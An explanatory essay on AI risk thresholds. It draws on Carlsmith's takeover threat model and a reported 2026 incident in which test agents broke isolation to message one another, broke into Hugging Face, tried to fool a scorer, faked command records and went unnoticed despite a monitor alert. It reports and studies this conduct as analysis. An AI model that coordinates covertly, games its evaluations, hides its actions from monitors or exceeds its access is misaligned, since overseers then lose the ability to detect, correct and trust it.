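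Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model fails any one test 5% of the time if it isn't hiding anything. Its chance of passing 100 independent tests is:

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

A perfect test record would then cut the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 0.07%. If a misaligned model can recognise the tests and pass them all, the same record leaves the probability at 10%. More tests of the same kind would not help, whereas a few more centuries of observation would reveal a collapse in West Antarctica.

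Researchers do have some advantages with AI. They can run the same AI model thousands of times under different conditions, and many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning can reveal a plan that the model conceals in its final answer, but only as long as the reasoning stays readable and honest. OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

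### Whether gradual deployment removes the decisive moment

Some researchers argue that people must get AI alignment right on the "first critical try", because nobody could learn from a failure that killed or disempowered everyone. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties this idea to the first time AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, safety depends on what the systems choose to do. People may not know when this has happened.

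In the fold equation, the system starts to move once the forcing passes the limit. But a decisive advantage is only an ability, so AI systems could have one for years without any visible change.

Gradual deployment might prevent any single system from gaining this advantage. Carlsmith thinks people should aim for that by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any one AI. However, that defence would probably rely on other AI systems. If only an AI can stop an AI hacker, the attacking and defending systems might be able to take over by coordinating. Carlsmith thinks some group of systems will probably be in this position eventually if development continues unabated. People could delay this by relying less on AI for defence, or by denying the systems any private way to communicate.

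AI systems could also disempower people without coordinating, if enough of them sought power at about the same time. Suppose a takeover requires five systems to act in the same month, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of doing so. The chance that all five act is 1 in 100,000 if they decide independently, but 1 in 10 if they are copies that react identically to the same event. Carlsmith suggests a war or natural disaster could be such an event, because it would improve many systems' chances of success at once. Failures spread over a longer period are less dangerous because people have time to correct one before the next.

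Deploying AI gradually does not by itself remove the decisive moment, and it can make that moment harder to notice. It does give people more chances to learn from small failures. Carlsmith points out that the moon landing worked the first time because engineers had learned enough from less dangerous tests. The same approach would fail for AI if low stakes were the reason systems behaved well in small tests.

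### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Around 700 joined the attack. They had been given a test of hacking skill that included impossible tasks, and most of the attackers were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

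OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a series of earlier signs:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving messages for one another |
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised software offline |
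| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and links it to the attack |

OpenAI's staff had therefore seen part of the problem more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response. According to its report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp how important the messages were. The agents had not hidden their activity well enough to escape notice, so the main failure was in how people responded.

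In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant while the rate of more serious cases rose sharply, so anyone who tracked only the overall rate would have missed the increase.

The incident is weak evidence for a threshold. Within hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents were taking part, and each newcomer could make the board more useful to the others, which looks like a self-reinforcing process. But OpenAI also launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, which would have increased activity anyway. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended, so the growth did not sustain itself without new agents, although other agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems.

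The agents' circumstances seem to have mattered more than their number. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents with longer to work were also more likely to join in. A developer might therefore see no trouble for months, then a lot when a few conditions coincide.

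OpenAI was testing these agents, not serving customers with them, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. It later found that the normal ChatGPT set-up could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them during this test. This is reassuring about any single run, but a large number of runs could still produce regular failures. If safeguards reduced serious failures from one run in 10,000 to one in a million, a service with a million runs a day would still have about one failure daily. The total risk would grow with use, as it does for a stock hazard.

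The attack also gives some support to worries about concealment. Agents had faked records of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. All the fakes it found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood investigator, says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. METR cannot rule out better-hidden tampering. It also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and the model it used had taken part in the attack.

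Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, fears in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the attack may be the last clear warning, because future agents could hide their actions better. She writes that, compared with incidents known six months earlier, the attack "feels like it’s more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. One reader objected that most routes to a takeover, such as a sudden robot coup, would not be available within the next six months. The transcripts support her concern about concealment, but "more than 50%" is an impression, not a measurement. Nobody knows how far away a takeover is, or whether progress towards one would be steady.

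### Limits on totals, speed and temporary excess

A carbon budget has no close counterpart in AI because there is no total to limit, but a speed limit is easier to transfer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in an essay on 30 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes its purpose as preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

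The effect of the 14-day wait depends on how quickly one model follows another. The table assumes that all work on the next model stops during the wait.

| Days between models without the wait | Days with the wait | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 194 | 93% |
| 60 | 74 | 81% |
| 14 | 28 | 50% |
| 7 | 21 | 33% |

The rule allows at most 26 rounds a year, so it would barely matter today but would slow a runaway feedback considerably. It would slow research less than the table suggests because older models could keep working. It also doesn't limit how much each new model improves on the last.

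The simulated Atlantic circulation survived slow warming because the deep ocean had time to adjust, but extra time in AI development helps only if people use it, for example to improve monitoring and security. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring. The pause is partial because smaller experiments continue.

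Overshoot, or temporarily exceeding a threshold, is the climate idea that applies least well to AI. Greenland's ice could survive a temporary overshoot because it takes centuries to respond. The agents attacked Hugging Face three days after they set up their main message board, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until six days after the attack had ended. A plan to exceed a safe level of capability and correct this later would need much faster detection.

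OpenAI made this kind of correction in September, when it stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had its own agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood described weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers had not verified this.

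Anthropic says no safety incident caused its delay. Delaying before something goes wrong is a better response to an unknown threshold than pausing only afterward, because the first clear sign might come too late.

### Agreed lines in place of unknown ones

AI companies have also set their own thresholds, much as governments chose 1.5°C and 2°C. The highest level of dangerous capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is Critical. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level for cybersecurity. It responded with tighter controls rather than a halt. Two days after publication, it began a limited release and restricted the most powerful cyber features to a small group of testers.

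Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. Semafor reported that version 3.0 dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If every company followed this rule and none had a significant lead, none would have to pause. Anthropic can still choose to stop, as its November delay shows, but competitors cannot count on it to do so.

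In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate pause.

On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But in November OpenAI wrote that it still made safety decisions without knowing whether others followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". By then it had released new versions of its models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*).

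Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would hold their models at an agreed perplexity score until they could monitor the models well enough to continue. But he has not named the first score, and no binding agreement exists. As in the experiments with uncertain thresholds, penalties would probably be needed to keep companies to a shared target. Amodei wants Congress to make such rules mandatory, with outside audits and a regulator that could ban the release of a model it found too dangerous.

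### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI down would delay its benefits as well as its dangers. This objection is stronger for AI than for carbon dioxide, because a wind farm can replace a coal plant's electricity without its emissions, whereas a medical discovery that needs a better AI has no substitute. If a new model would save 10,000 lives a year, a six-week delay would mean about 1,150 more deaths. But if the delay reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save about 8,000 lives on average. These numbers are invented, but they show that a pause needs to reduce risk to be justified, and that even a small reduction could be enough.

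Holding back could also leave defenders weaker. OpenAI predicts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. If only the most careful companies slowed down, attackers could catch up with them. But companies can use existing models for defence while they hold back new ones. During OpenAI's September pause, an exercise with its own agents uncovered a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool.

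The companies that want a slower pace may benefit from it. Compulsory audits would be harder for a small competitor to afford than for Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November. A cap on capability could also protect companies that are already near it. These possible benefits are a good reason to have outsiders set the rules, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary.

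The most common geopolitical objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for six months longer, Chinese companies would start learning from it about six months later, so the gap might hardly change.

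Limits on computing power would reduce the United States' lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it. If each step in capability requires twice as much computing power as the last, a company that gives up half its chips falls only one step behind. These estimates could be too optimistic if Chinese companies obtained more chips or stole an unreleased model. Delaying releases also still lets companies use their newest models internally, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had never been released outside OpenAI.
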